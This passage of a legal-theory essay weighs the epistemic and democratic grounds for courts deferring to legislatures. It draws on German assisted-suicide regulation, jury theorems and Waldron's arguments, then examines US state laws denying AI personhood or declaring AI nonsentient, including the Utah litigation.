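The Court had left the Bundestag wide powers to regulate assisted suicide, and members tried to use them. *FAQ Suizidhilfe* (2023), a guide by Bundestag member Mathias Stein, describes three cross-party bills that had their first reading in June 2022. The sponsors of two of these bills later merged them. Lars Castellucci's group wanted to restore a general ban to the Criminal Code, with a few exceptions. The group around Katrin Helling-Plahr and Renate Künast wanted a separate act on suicide assistance that would secure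 the right to a self-determined death and give people safe access to lethal drugs.

Both bills failed on 6 July 2023. In *Viel Lärm um nichts* ("Much ado about nothing"), Rosemarie Will considered this the lesser evil for people who want to die. She was writing for the Humanistische Union, a civil liberties group that had opposed section 217 before the Court. After the vote, the group wrote that helping with a suicide was not a crime and that the medical chambers had been forced to drop their prohibitions, but that doctors and pharmacists still could not legally supply a lethal drug for a suicide.

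Parliamentary deadlock has opposite effects in Germany and Britain. When a British bill fails, the 1961 ban on assisted suicide remains in force. In Germany, the Court had already removed that country's ban, so when the Bundestag could not agree, assisted suicide stayed legal and largely unregulated. Deadlock does not prove in either country that elected members prefer the law as it stands.

Experience since the ruling has provided some of the evidence that was missing in 2020. FAZ's *Wie Deutschland die Suizidhilfe regeln sollte* (2026) reports that assisted suicides have steadily increased and that most known cases go through organisations. It also reports that early studies, individual cases and court judgments point to shortcomings in the advice people receive and in how helpers check that a decision is free. These shortcomings support the Bundestag's fear of careless associations more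 than its fear of social pressure. They are also better evidence for safeguards than for a ban, because counselling and proper assessment would address them directly.

A cross-party group of members was again drafting a bill in May 2026. In September the German Jurists' Congress, an influential meeting of lawyers that advises on law reform, also called for a statute. *Regulierung der Sterbehilfe* (beck-aktuell, 2026) reports that the Congress's criminal law section voted by a clear majority for documented medical advice and assessment, mandatory licences for organisations, and fines for breaking the rules. A proposal to ban the organisations and punish violations received no support.

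Such a ban might not always be unconstitutional. The Court objected to section 217 as long as the alternatives to an association existed only in theory. They were only theoretical partly because the medical chambers prohibited doctors from helping. Now that those prohibitions are gone, the Bundestag could argue that patients no longer need associations. It would have to show that enough doctors are willing to help and have lawful means to do so, but the large share of cases that still go through organisations suggests that it could not yet show this.

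## How strong each ground is

A court that credits a legislature with superior knowledge, as the High Court did in *Conway*, should be able to say where that knowledge comes from.

Legislatures have good ways of acquiring knowledge. A parliamentary committee can call witnesses whom neither side in a lawsuit would choose, visit other countries and spend a year on its report. Ministries employ specialists, and anyone can reply to a public consultation. Members also hear from constituents whose problems never reach a court. A judge mostly has to rely on the evidence the parties present.

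A legislature's research helps only if the members who vote use it. Most did not sit on the committee and have little time to read its report. On ordinary business they follow their party, so debate seldom changes the result. The Canadian Parliament had the Fraser Report's research on prostitution and largely ignored it. In *Quila*, the British government could have investigated how common forced marriage was, but the minister had not tried. A court that defers because the other branch could have found out more may therefore be relying on an inquiry that never took place.

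### Chan's test for claims of expertise

Chan proposes checking such claims by distinguishing first-order reasons from second-order reasons, which concern who is making the judgment. A judge persuaded by the government's evidence has a first-order reason to agree with the government, while a judge who defers relies on a second-order reason. Chan defends deference when the judge's own reasons are evenly balanced, or so unclear that the judge cannot tell how strong they are.

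Judges already defer to medical experts. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords had to decide whether hospital doctors were negligent when they failed to intubate a child. The medical experts disagreed, and both sides had strong arguments. The judges found for the doctors and gave much weight to the standing of the defence's main witness, "a most distinguished expert".

The Human Rights Act requires the government to justify any limit on a right, and Chan thinks a court unfairly lightens this burden if it simply presumes official expertise. Experienced staff and careful procedures are relevant, but she compares relying on them alone to drawing conclusions from a hypothesis without testing it. She thinks the court should also look at the institution's record. The government would start by showing that the institution had judged similar questions correctly. The claimant could reply with examples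 of its mistakes, and the government would then have to show that the institution had corrected the faults behind them or that those faults did not matter in this case. Recent judgments on closely similar questions would count most. To keep trials manageable, Chan suggests that courts might ignore anything more than ten years old.

Chan's test would change the outcome of some cases. In *Farrakhan* (2002), the Home Secretary kept the American preacher Louis Farrakhan out of Britain because of a risk to public order, and relied on intelligence that he would not disclose. The Court of Appeal thought the arguments evenly balanced but upheld the decision, partly because the Home Secretary was "far better" placed to judge. Aileen Kavanagh defends the ruling as a sensible response to missing information. Chan objects that the judges did not openly ask how reliable the intelligence was or why they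 could not see it. She accepts that governments may rarely be able to prove their record in national security cases, and concludes that courts should rarely defer to their expertise in such cases.

Parliaments would find Chan's test even harder to meet than ministries do. A security service judges the same kind of threat every week, so it builds a record that someone can check. A parliament may vote on assisted dying once every ten years, with different members each time, and if it keeps the ban, nobody learns whether its fears about repeal were correct. A parliament would therefore seldom earn deference under the test for its predictions about a contested moral question, though it might earn some for a specific finding by a committee that had examined the evidence closely.

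### Allan's objection

The constitutional theorist T. R. S. Allan thinks judges should never defer for second-order reasons. In his view, expertise matters in court only if it produces convincing arguments about the case at hand. A judge will accept such arguments on their merits without needing to defer, and a weak argument for limiting someone's right does not become stronger just because a well-informed body makes it.

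Allan argues that judges who defer anyway abandon their duty to enforce their own best judgment of the claimant's rights. He also says they favour the government, because the claimant loses for lack of qualifications and cannot answer expertise that the government never turns into an argument. Finally, he thinks they weaken a "legal culture of justification" by letting the government win without fully justifying what it did.

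Kavanagh replies that deferring to someone who knows more is "a rational response" to a judge's uncertainty. Alison Young, another public lawyer, warns that a court which ignores better information may enforce the wrong rights. Allan's position leaves room for Kavanagh's reply. He thinks every legal case has one right answer but accepts that reasonable people can disagree about what it is, so a careful judge will sometimes be unsure. Chan adds that her procedure deals with the complaint about fairness, because the claimant can challenge the evidence of expertise like any other evidence.

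Jeff King relies more on the fallibility of judges and treats their uncertainty as a reason for restraint in itself. His reply is the weakest, because parliament may be just as uncertain.

Allan is right about most of the evidence in these cases. The studies from Oregon and the Netherlands were public, and a government that thought they supported a ban could explain why in court. By the end of a trial like the one in *Carter*, the government has had the chance to turn nearly all of its expertise into arguments. But his critics are right about the few cases where real doubt remains and one body has shown that it judges such questions better.

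His objection also applies to the democratic ground, where the replies about uncertainty don't help, because a vote in parliament is not evidence that the claimant lacks a right. Anyone who wants judges to give such a vote weight has to explain why a judge should sometimes not enforce her own best view of what rights people have.

### Is anyone an expert on morals?

A record of moral judgment is hard to test, because the tester must already know the right answers. Hindsight helps a little on questions where nearly everyone now agrees, and on those both courts and legislatures have a mixed record. American courts struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935. But in *Brown* (1954) the US Supreme Court ruled against the racial segregation that elected state governments had imposed in schools. In the 1960s the British Parliament legalised homosexual acts between consenting men, which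 an earlier Parliament had made a crime.

Judges have no special training in moral philosophy. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) quotes Ronald Dworkin, a leading defender of judicial review, admitting that Supreme Court justices' insight into such questions is "not spectacularly special". Waldron also complains that precedent gets in judges' way. *Carter* illustrates this, because the judges had to decide whether the trial judge could depart from *Rodriguez* before they could reconsider the ban. Members of parliament can go straight to the moral question, and Waldron admires how they did so in the British debates of the 1960s on abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty.

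Some people reason about morals better than others. They notice inconsistencies, get the facts right and discount their own interests. But people do not become judges or members of parliament mainly because they have these qualities. So neither a court nor a parliament has much reason to defer to the other on the ground that it has more moral insight.

### Could a legislature's size make up for this?

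Legislatures have many more members than courts, and many people voting together can be more reliable than any one of them. *The Lure of Large Numbers* (Ferejohn 2010) reviews two books, by Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, on how far American courts should defer to larger bodies.

The mathematical basis for the idea is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its conditions. A group chooses by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same chance of being right, greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, larger groups are more reliable, and the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

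Suppose three voters are each right 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another. All three will be right 34.3 per cent of the time, and exactly two will be right 44.1 per cent of the time. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, more often than any single voter. The House of Commons has 650 members, so 649 is a realistic size for a legislature, and an odd number avoids ties.

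| Voters | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 9 independent judges | 70% | About 90% |
| 649 independent legislators | 52% | About 85% |
| 649 independent legislators | 48% | About 15% |
| 649 legislators in three blocs | 52% for each bloc | About 53% |

If 649 legislators are each right 52 per cent of the time, together they do almost as well as nine good judges, and at 52.5 per cent they would match them. Goodin and Spiekermann ask how much more competent the members of a small group must be to make up for their smaller numbers. In this example, nine judges would each have to be right about 66 per cent of the time to equal the legislators at 52 per cent.

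But if each legislator is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, adding more of them makes the majority less reliable. If each is right 48 per cent of the time, a majority of the 649 is wrong about 85 per cent of the time. Waldron notes that Condorcet himself doubted whether voters would meet the condition of doing better than chance. They might well fail to meet it when most of them share a prejudice against the people whose rights are at stake.

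Party discipline removes most of the benefit of having many members. If members vote in three solid blocs, any two of which make a majority, there are in effect only three voters. A free vote, like those on assisted dying in Britain, lets members follow their own judgment and could raise the legislature's chance of being right from 53 per cent towards 85. But if each bloc was right only 48 per cent of the time, a free vote would lower that chance from about 47 per cent to about 15, assuming members voted independently with the same competence. So a free vote strengthens the case for deferring to parliament's judgment only if there is some other reason to think that its members judge such questions well.

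Members do not become independent just because their parties let them vote freely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a secret ballot does not make voters independent if the same things influence them all, such as shared evidence or shared ways of thinking. Members of parliament read the same briefings and newspapers. Judges on one court have heard the same arguments and had much the same training, so 90 per cent is too high for them as well.

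Suppose, for example, that on four questions out of five the evidence points the right way and each voter is right 60 per cent of the time. On the fifth, a misleading study or a common prejudice leaves each voter right only 40 per cent of the time. Each voter is then right 56 per cent of the time on average, and by Condorcet's theorem a majority vote among 649 such voters would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. In fact the majority gets nearly all the easier questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time. Nine voters would be right only about 64 per cent of the time on the same questions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) use more defensible assumptions than Condorcet's to prove a similar result, that large groups make mistakes but still do better than small ones.

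This gives a legislature some advantage over a court if their members are equally competent and equally well informed, but after a long trial the judges are better informed. The theorem also applies only if there is a correct answer, so someone who thinks that moral questions have none cannot use it to defend either institution. Even someone who thinks they have correct answers must still show that legislators find them more often than not.

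The recent British votes on assisted dying show how little counting votes can settle. If all voters are equally competent and independent, opposing votes cancel out, and only the margin counts as evidence. Suppose that each member is right 52 per cent of the time, and that someone starts with no opinion. The majority of 23 for the bill in June 2025 should make her about 86 per cent confident that the bill was right. Taken alone, the majority of 16 against the new bill in September 2026 should make her about 78 per cent confident that the new bill was wrong. By the same rule, a five-to-four court ruling provides no more evidence than one judge's opinion.

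Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, defends judicial review without claiming that judges have better moral judgment. He argues that if protecting rights too little is usually a worse mistake than protecting them too much, it makes sense to give courts a chance to stop a law that the legislature wrongly let through. This argument works well when only the claimant has a serious right at stake. It is weaker for assisted dying, because the ban also protects other people's lives, and a court that wrongly removes it may protect their rights too little.

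### Waldron's argument from equal voice

The democratic ground does not need any of these comparisons of competence. Waldron imagines a citizen who thinks that a new law gets people's rights wrong and asks why she should accept it. His argument assumes a society with:

- democratic institutions in reasonably good order, including a legislature elected by all adults;
- courts in reasonably good order, which are not representative bodies;
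- a commitment to individual and minority rights among most citizens and officials;
- lasting disagreement, in good faith, about what those rights are.

The citizen first asks why a few hundred legislators should decide for everyone. Waldron answers that she had the same vote as every other citizen in choosing them. She then asks why the legislature did not give more weight to the members who agreed with her. He replies that majority voting gives each person's view as much weight as it can have while everyone else's counts equally.

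A court has a weaker claim to democratic authority. Elected politicians may have appointed the judges, which gives them some democratic standing, but voters cannot remove them at the next election. It is also unclear why judges should settle their disagreements by majority vote. Citizens have a moral claim to an equal say because the law governs them, and legislators share in that claim because they represent citizens, but judges do not represent anyone. In *Five to Four* (2014), Waldron gives the example of *Citizens United* (2010), in which the US Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down part of a campaign spending law that the House of Representatives had passed by 240 votes to 189.

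He also mentions Nebraska's constitution, which requires at least five of the state's seven Supreme Court judges to agree before the court can hold a statute unconstitutional. A rule like this is a good way to put the democratic ground into practice, because it protects the legislature's choice in close cases without requiring any judge to pretend that she finds the law more convincing than she does.

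Waldron's reply to the citizen also answers Allan. When people disagree in good faith about rights, a judge's best view is one more view in the disagreement, and she needs a reason to impose it on everybody else. But this argument supports less deference than British judges have sometimes justified by similar ideas. Waldron objects to strong review, in which courts can refuse to apply a statute. He treats the British declaration of incompatibility as weak review and does not attack it, so a judge who refuses even to consider a declaration needs a further argument. His argument bears more directly on *Carter* and the German ruling. He counts Canada as a strong-review system because its legislatures rarely use their power to override Charter rights.

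Waldron's argument also depends on its assumptions. He accepts that courts may have a role when prejudice isolates a minority so badly that it cannot find political allies, but losing a vote is not enough to qualify. Sex workers are a plausible example, since many people despise their trade and those who break the law risk arrest if they complain. Paul Lamb is a less obvious one, because many members of parliament sympathised with people in his position and opposed changing the law out of concern for others. Waldron warns that even where the exception applies, courts help only if judges are less prejudiced than legislators. His answer to the dissatisfied citizen also doesn't apply to anyone without a vote.

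### Legitimacy or truth

The political theorist Richard Bellamy defends legislatures in a similar way. He thinks that because people don't all agree on any procedure for finding moral truth, our reasons for choosing one have "more to do with its legitimating than its epistemic properties". People who lose need to feel that they should accept the decision anyway.

*Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review* (Hickey 2022) explains the distinction with a comparison from the philosopher A. John Simmons. An insurance company may be efficient and generous, but that gives it no right to make anyone buy its policies. Likewise, a state may have just laws on health care or marriage and still lack the authority to impose them. If Bellamy is right, it is not enough for a court to show that its answer on assisted dying is better than parliament's.

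Hickey agrees with Bellamy that legitimacy comes first, but denies that this settles the matter against courts. He argues that defenders of judicial review can justify it as part of a system whose authority citizens have reason to accept. They need not rely on the belief that judges know best, which critics often attribute to them. Hickey draws on John Rawls, who held that political power is legitimate when officials use it under a constitution whose essentials free and equal citizens could reasonably endorse. Citizens might well endorse a constitution that lets a person who loses a vote about her basic rights put her case to an independent judge.

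This is a good answer to anyone who thinks legitimacy comes only from elections, but it restricts what judges can do. *Beware these Dworkinian Wolves (in 'Neo-Elyian' Clothing)* (Hickey, 2024) criticises Kavanagh for judging institutions mainly by the justice of their results. Hickey thinks a judge should not choose an outcome because she finds it morally more attractive. She needs legal reasons that reach beyond the case in front of her, so that the losing side has some prospect of accepting the ruling. The *Bedford* reasoning comes close to this standard because it did not depend on whether prostitution is wrong. The German court took a side on the moral question, so its ruling is further from the standard.

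Trueblood (2025), in *Judicial review, ouster clauses, and the democratic credentials of the judiciary*, goes further and denies that judges lack democratic legitimacy. She argues that elections are not necessary for democracy, because referendums and assemblies chosen by lot can also be democratic, and not sufficient, because dictatorships can hold elections too. A fair vote depends on independent judges to enforce election law. Statutes also need independent judges to make them effective and apply them equally, because parliament is not the kind of body that can apply its own rules equally to everyone. Courts and legislatures therefore share some of their democratic legitimacy.

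Her strongest point against Waldron concerns a majority that votes to disenfranchise a minority. Waldron defends a deliberately thin idea of equality, in which all votes count the same, because people disagree about anything richer. But someone has to decide who gets a vote before votes are counted, and majority voting cannot settle that fairly by itself. In a case like *Hirst*, on the British ban on voting by prisoners, members of parliament could not fully justify the ban to the prisoners by pointing to an election in which the prisoners had no vote.

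Trueblood's argument is much less helpful on assisted dying. She is mainly concerned with ouster clauses, by which parliament tries to stop courts from reviewing certain decisions. Democracy may need judges who apply the Suicide Act equally, but it does not follow that they should decide whether the Act strikes a fair balance. She accepts that judges and legislators are different kinds of representatives, so even if both are democratic, the legislature may have the better claim to choose how much risk society should tolerate.

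### When the two grounds pull apart

Sometimes a body knows more than the court but has no mandate. A medical association may understand how depression affects patients who ask to die, or an expert commission may have studied a question that parliament never debated. The court should test this knowledge as it would test any expert's, and rely on it if real doubt remains and the body has a good record. It should not let the experts decide how much risk is acceptable, because their knowledge does not give them the authority to make that decision.

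In the reverse case, parliament has voted on the very question but the court has better evidence. Before *Carter*, the Canadian House of Commons had rejected assisted dying by a large majority, and Justice Lynn Smith then heard far more evidence than most members can have read. In such a case, the court should make its own findings of fact but defer to parliament's vote if the moral choice is close, and say openly that it is doing so. The claimants in *Carter* might still have won under this approach, since a total ban imposed severe suffering on people who were not vulnerable, but the Court would have had to explain why the balance was not close.

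If the vote depended on a mistake, the court should correct the mistake first. Members who voted for a ban because they thought patients had other ways to get help did not necessarily choose to leave them without help. The judge should ask whether the ban is still defensible without that belief. If it is not, the judge can issue a declaration of incompatibility, or a suspended ruling where the court has stronger powers, so that elected members can choose again with the right facts.

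A legislature may also have investigated thoroughly but have a weak claim to authority, because the law changes who can vote or burdens people whom prejudice keeps out of politics. The court can then use the legislature's findings but should weigh the competing interests itself.

If a government has neither investigated nor won the approval of elected members, as with an old ban that nobody has reviewed, a national court should not defer on either ground. If the evidence is still unclear after a trial, the government should normally lose, because it has to justify the limit on the right. A recent vote can change that if nobody can discover the facts and a mistake in either direction would be serious. Elected members may then choose which mistake to risk, provided they first made a real effort to find out.

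## Statutes on AI personhood and sentience in the United States and Britain

Since 2022, several American states have passed or considered laws on whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems can have rights or feelings. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights or duties, and it neither requires nor proves sentience. For example, a company can own property and go to court even though it feels nothing, and a dog is legally property even though it can suffer.

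A legislature has a stronger case for judicial deference on AI personhood than on AI sentience. Elected members have a strong claim to choose whether the law should treat an AI system as a person. Whether the system can suffer is a question of fact that nobody yet knows how to settle, and a majority vote cannot make the answer true. Utah's legislature decided only on personhood, while legislators in Ohio and Missouri have proposed to declare the answer on sentience as well. In Britain, Parliament passed a law on sentience that covers only animals and gives an expert committee a part in applying it.

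### Utah's rule on who can be a person

House Bill 249 added the chapter *Legal Personhood* (2024) to the Utah Code. Under it, no governmental entity may "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, real property, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects, weather, plants, animals or any other organism that is not human. Governmental entities include the courts and the Legislature.

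The chapter does not mention consciousness or sentience. A legislator who expected AI systems to suffer one day could still have voted for it, just as someone who knows that dogs feel pain can think they should not own property. Utah can also still protect things on the chapter's list, such as animals, and cruelty to animals remains a crime there.

According to *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* (Williams, 2024), the Utah House approved the bill by 58 votes to 11 in January 2024 and the Senate approved it by 19 to 6 in February. The law took effect on 1 May. Its sponsor, Walt Brooks, told members about a failed attempt to free an elephant from a New York zoo and about a Brazilian town that had used legal personhood to keep a river flowing to Indigenous communities. Another member, Norm Thurston, thought giving such things a person's rights would create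 "a whole morass of problems" and that other tools suited those problems better. Campaigners for the shrinking Great Salt Lake opposed the bill because personhood might have helped them get water to the lake. Mind Matters (2024), which supported the law, also discussed it as a response to environmentalists who wanted rights for the lake.

In these accounts, AI appears only as an item on a list, with no argument about it. That weakens the democratic ground for deference on AI, which depends on legislators having chosen deliberately. Utah's legislators clearly chose to keep lakes and elephants from becoming legal persons. Their vote for the words "artificial intelligence" also carries some weight, but a court would have less reason to treat it as a considered judgment about AI.

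Tony Rost, who directs an organisation called The Harder Problem, counts at least nine states that had introduced or passed laws against AI personhood or consciousness by June 2026 in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review. Idaho enacted such a law in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's list of eleven categories. The Washington bill followed a vote in the city of Everett to give the Snohomish River legal rights, and its sponsor called it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". Rost concludes that most of these states never debated AI consciousness on its own terms.

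### *Ban and Nonhuman Rights Project v Utah*

Joel Ban, a Salt Lake City lawyer, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, sued Utah in January 2025. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* asks a state court to declare that the whole law violates Utah's constitution. It does not ask the court to recognise any animal, lake or AI system as a person.

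The plaintiffs' main claim concerns the separation of powers. Utah has adopted the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, and common-law judges have sometimes treated nonhuman things as persons. In 1902 the US Supreme Court wrote that a ship acquires "a personality of her own" when she is launched. The plaintiffs argue that deciding who can hold common-law rights is a core function of the courts, and that the Legislature has taken it over by fixing the answer for every future case. They rely on Utah rulings that no branch may dominate another in its proper sphere.

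In March 2025, the State asked the judge to dismiss the case. The Office of the Utah Attorney General's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* relies on a 2019 decision in which the Utah Supreme Court accepted that the legislature may "recalibrate and even reverse" judge-made rules. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum Opposing Motion Authorized by Rule 12(b)* (2025) concedes that the legislature has this power, but denies that it extends to removing a whole subject from the courts.

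The State has the stronger argument. If Utah's judges recognised an elephant as a person under the common law, the legislature could reverse them the next day, as the plaintiffs more or less accept. It is hard to see why it may not do the same in advance. The plaintiffs' distinction would matter more if the law had taken existing rights from people or animals, but the State points out that no American court had recognised an animal as a legal person.

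The plaintiffs make three further claims under the Utah constitution:

| Clause | Plaintiffs' claim | State's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No law may irrevocably grant a privilege | The law binds future legislatures, because the Legislature is one of the bodies that may not recognise nonhuman persons | Any later legislature can amend or repeal it |
| Every person has a remedy in court for an injury | Pets are the beneficiaries of trusts for their care, and nobody can enforce those trusts if a pet cannot hold a right | The clause protects people, not animals |
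| Judicial power belongs to the courts | The Legislature has in effect decided future cases itself | The Legislature may change common-law rules |

The first of these claims matters most for deference. If the 2024 Legislature had bound its successors, a judge who upheld the law out of respect for elected members would also be disregarding the elected members of 2034. The State avoids this problem by insisting that the law is not "set in stone". That seems right, since a legislature can normally repeal an ordinary statute by passing another. But that reading makes the law's instruction to the Legislature nearly pointless, and the plaintiffs can fairly ask why members included it.

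The State also argues that the plaintiffs lack standing, meaning that they are not the right people to bring the case. Utah's courts have sometimes heard plaintiffs who suffered no injury of their own if they were suited to argue an issue of great public importance. The State thinks others are better placed to sue, such as someone who wants to leave money in trust for a pet, and adds that there is "no public clamor" for giving animals human rights. It also cites a 2025 statute, Senate Bill 203, which requires plaintiffs in many private lawsuits to show an injury of their own.

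The plaintiffs reply that since 2006 Utah's Supreme Court has required only an appropriate party, not the most appropriate one. They also argue that the 2025 statute took effect after they sued and does not apply to constitutional challenges. To show the issue's importance, they quote the bill's sponsor, who told a Senate committee that nonhuman personhood was "really quite a big issue".

The State's other examples of better plaintiffs do not help it much. It cites cases in other states about captive chimpanzees and elephants and suggests that similar facts might arise in Utah, but the Nonhuman Rights Project brought those cases. The problem is worse for AI, because there is no equivalent of a pet trust, and an AI system cannot sue when the law under challenge stops courts from recognising it as a person. If nobody else has standing either, no court will ever review that part of the law.

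The State's last argument is that the case raises a political question. American courts use the political question doctrine to decline a dispute, for example when they have no legal standards for resolving it or would first have to make a policy decision that isn't theirs to make. The State thinks both are true of animal rights. In its brief, it asks whether dolphins deserve rights more than dogs, whether dogs deserve them more than squirrels, and where ants rank.

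The judge does not have to answer these hard questions. The plaintiffs want a ruling on whether the Legislature exceeded its powers, and judges can interpret a constitution without ranking dolphins and ants. The State also took its test from *Childers-Gray* (2021), an awkward source because the Utah Supreme Court answered the political-question objection in that case with "a resounding no" and held that judges could decide petitions to change a person's legal sex.

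The State is relying on an unusually strong form of the democratic ground for deference. It describes the legislature's power as broad and plenary, maintains that significant policy issues "are best left to the legislative branch", and offers the passage of the law as evidence of what most citizens of Utah want. It does not claim that legislators studied animal minds or knew more about them than a court could learn. Nor does its complaint about missing standards imply that legislators know more than judges, because if the question has no standards for judges to apply, legislators cannot be expert in them either.

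Although AI comes first in the statute's list, the State's brief is almost entirely about animals. The State warns of zoo closures, an end to hunting, and disruption to farming and medical research. Some of its arguments would be weaker for AI. For example, it argues that animals cannot have human rights partly because they cannot carry out the corresponding duties. An AI system can at least follow instructions and keep to the terms of a contract, though it is unclear what punishing one would mean. The plaintiffs also say little about AI. Their complaint mentions in passing that human-level AI may be only decades away, but the organisation exists to win rights for animals.

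One of the plaintiffs' lawyers explains in Davis's *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed* that the State could file once more after their reply of 4 April 2025, and the judge would then hear argument or rule on the papers. Rost described the case as still pending in June 2026. Judges elsewhere can still consider claims that animals have legal rights. The Nonhuman Rights Project announced that Hawaii's Supreme Court would hear argument on 9 November 2026 about whether two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo have a right to liberty, a claim that a Utah court could not grant while House Bill 249 is in force.

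### Ohio and Missouri: declaring that AI is not sentient

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced in 2025 by the Republican representative Thaddeus Claggett, goes further than Utah's law. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" in state law and bar them from personhood. Under the bill, nobody could consider them to possess "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". This presumably binds officials and courts, since a state could hardly forbid its citizens from having opinions about AI.

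The Missouri General Assembly's *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* uses nearly the same words. Both bills also prevent AI systems from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors.

Neither the Ohio bill nor the Missouri bill had become law by the middle of 2026. The Ohio House of Representatives' official page for *House Bill 469* still showed the bill in a House committee in April. It will lapse on 31 December, when the legislature's two-year term ends, unless both chambers pass it first. In Missouri, a House committee merged two bills into the present text. Rost still listed the state among those with pending bills in June, but Missouri's regular session had ended in May, and a bill that fails to pass by then has to start again the next year.

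The drafters expected that AI systems might one day seem sentient. Missouri's bill defines "emergent properties" as unprogrammed behaviour that "appears to mimic human sentience". The word "mimic" makes such behaviour an imitation of sentience by definition, when it might otherwise have counted as evidence. Neither Missouri's bill nor Ohio's uses the term "emergent properties" again after defining it. Ohio's definition of AI also includes artificial superintelligence, so the declaration would apply to systems that nobody has yet built or could have examined.

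The Ohio committee held three hearings in October and November 2025. Claggett spoke at the first, and supporters of the bill from the Alliance for Secure AI and a company called Falcon Forge AI gave evidence at the second. Claggett's own reasons were religious and legal, not scientific. Rost reports that when someone asked Claggett how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", meaning that God made humans in his own image. The Highland County Press quotes his other reason, that courts must be able to hold responsible the human who did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

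Claggett's theological reason supports a rule about personhood much better than a declaration about sentience. Many people who believe that only humans bear the image of God also believe that dogs feel pain. If being made in God's image is what makes someone a moral agent who can hold rights and answer for wrongs, then AI systems should not be legal persons, but they could still feel things.

The strongest argument for these bills concerns liability. News From The States sums up Claggett's aim as outlawing the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it". The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". A company whose software injures a patient would have a motive to blame the software, particularly if a court might treat it as a separate person with no money. Under Ohio's bill, the owner or user who directed the system is responsible for the harm,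 and the developer may be liable for a defective design. Developers cannot escape liability by labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained".

But the liability rules would work just as well without the declaration. A dog's owner is liable when it bites someone, whether or not dogs are conscious. Ohio's bill has a separate section under which an AI system cannot bear liability, and that section is sufficient by itself. Under the proportionality test, the declaration has little rational connection with this aim.

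Missouri's bill is also less strict with companies than its title suggests. A developer or deployer that follows a recognised risk-management standard would escape punitive damages and criminal liability, even in cases of gross negligence. Legislators may have good reasons to offer this protection, but those reasons concern business regulation rather than sentience.

### How American courts treat a legislature's findings

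American legislatures often write "findings" into their statutes, and judges give them different weight depending on what is at stake. For most economic and social laws, a court asks only whether the legislature could reasonably have believed facts that would justify the law. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), a state trial judge found, after hearing evidence, that a ban on plastic milk containers would not achieve its environmental aims. The US Supreme Court upheld the ban anyway, because the evidence was at least debatable and the state did not have to convince judges that it was right. In *Bedford*, by contrast, the Canadian judges deferred to the trial court's findings about society.

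Courts review a law more closely when it limits an important constitutional right. In the *Turner Broadcasting* cases of the 1990s, cable companies argued that a duty to carry local television stations violated their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. It gave two reasons for going no further and, unusually, kept them separate. The first was epistemic: Congress was better equipped than judges to gather and assess large amounts of data. In 1997 the Court added a democratic reason, that it owed the findings further deference out of respect for Congress's authority to legislate.

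Even then, a finding is not conclusive. *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007) concerned a federal ban on one method of abortion, when the US Constitution still protected a right to abortion. Congress had found that no medical school taught the method, but several did. The Court held that judges have an independent duty to review findings when constitutional rights are at stake. It still upheld the ban, because doctors disagreed about whether the method was ever necessary and the Court gave legislatures wide discretion where medicine is uncertain.

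The most useful precedent for AI is *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924). In 1922 Congress declared that a wartime housing emergency still existed in Washington, DC, and extended rent control there, which a landlord challenged. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a court may not "shut its eyes to an obvious mistake" when a law's validity depends on the truth of what the legislature declared. A law valid when passed could also cease to apply if the facts changed. The Supreme Court sent the case back so that a lower court could determine whether the emergency still existed.

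Suppose that Ohio enacts its bill and an Ohio city later makes it an offence to run AI systems in ways that cause them to suffer. A company prosecuted by the city would cite the bill's declaration that AI systems are nonsentient for all purposes, which would end the case because nonsentient systems cannot suffer. The prosecutor would want scientists to testify that the declaration is false. For now she would probably fail, because a reasonable legislator can believe that present AI systems feel nothing. The evidence might be different in twenty years, and *Chastleton* suggests how a lawyer could use it. But a court tests a finding only when a legal claim depends on it, and the prosecutor would still need a constitutional argument for setting the declaration aside.

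Utah's law would not raise this problem. The city could pass the same ordinance there without making any AI system a person, just as cruelty laws protect dogs without making them persons. If a scientist proved that some AI system can suffer, nothing in Utah's law would be false. Elected members would have a reason to reconsider the law, and it might be harder to defend, but they could still decide either way.

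Ohio could answer that its declaration was meant as a legal rule, since legislatures sometimes phrase rules as statements of fact. For example, California law used to presume, almost without exception, that a married woman's husband was the father of her child. In *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989), blood tests showed a 98 per cent probability that another man was the father. Four of the five judges who upheld the law treated the presumption as a rule about whom the state would recognise as a parent, so the tests did not matter.

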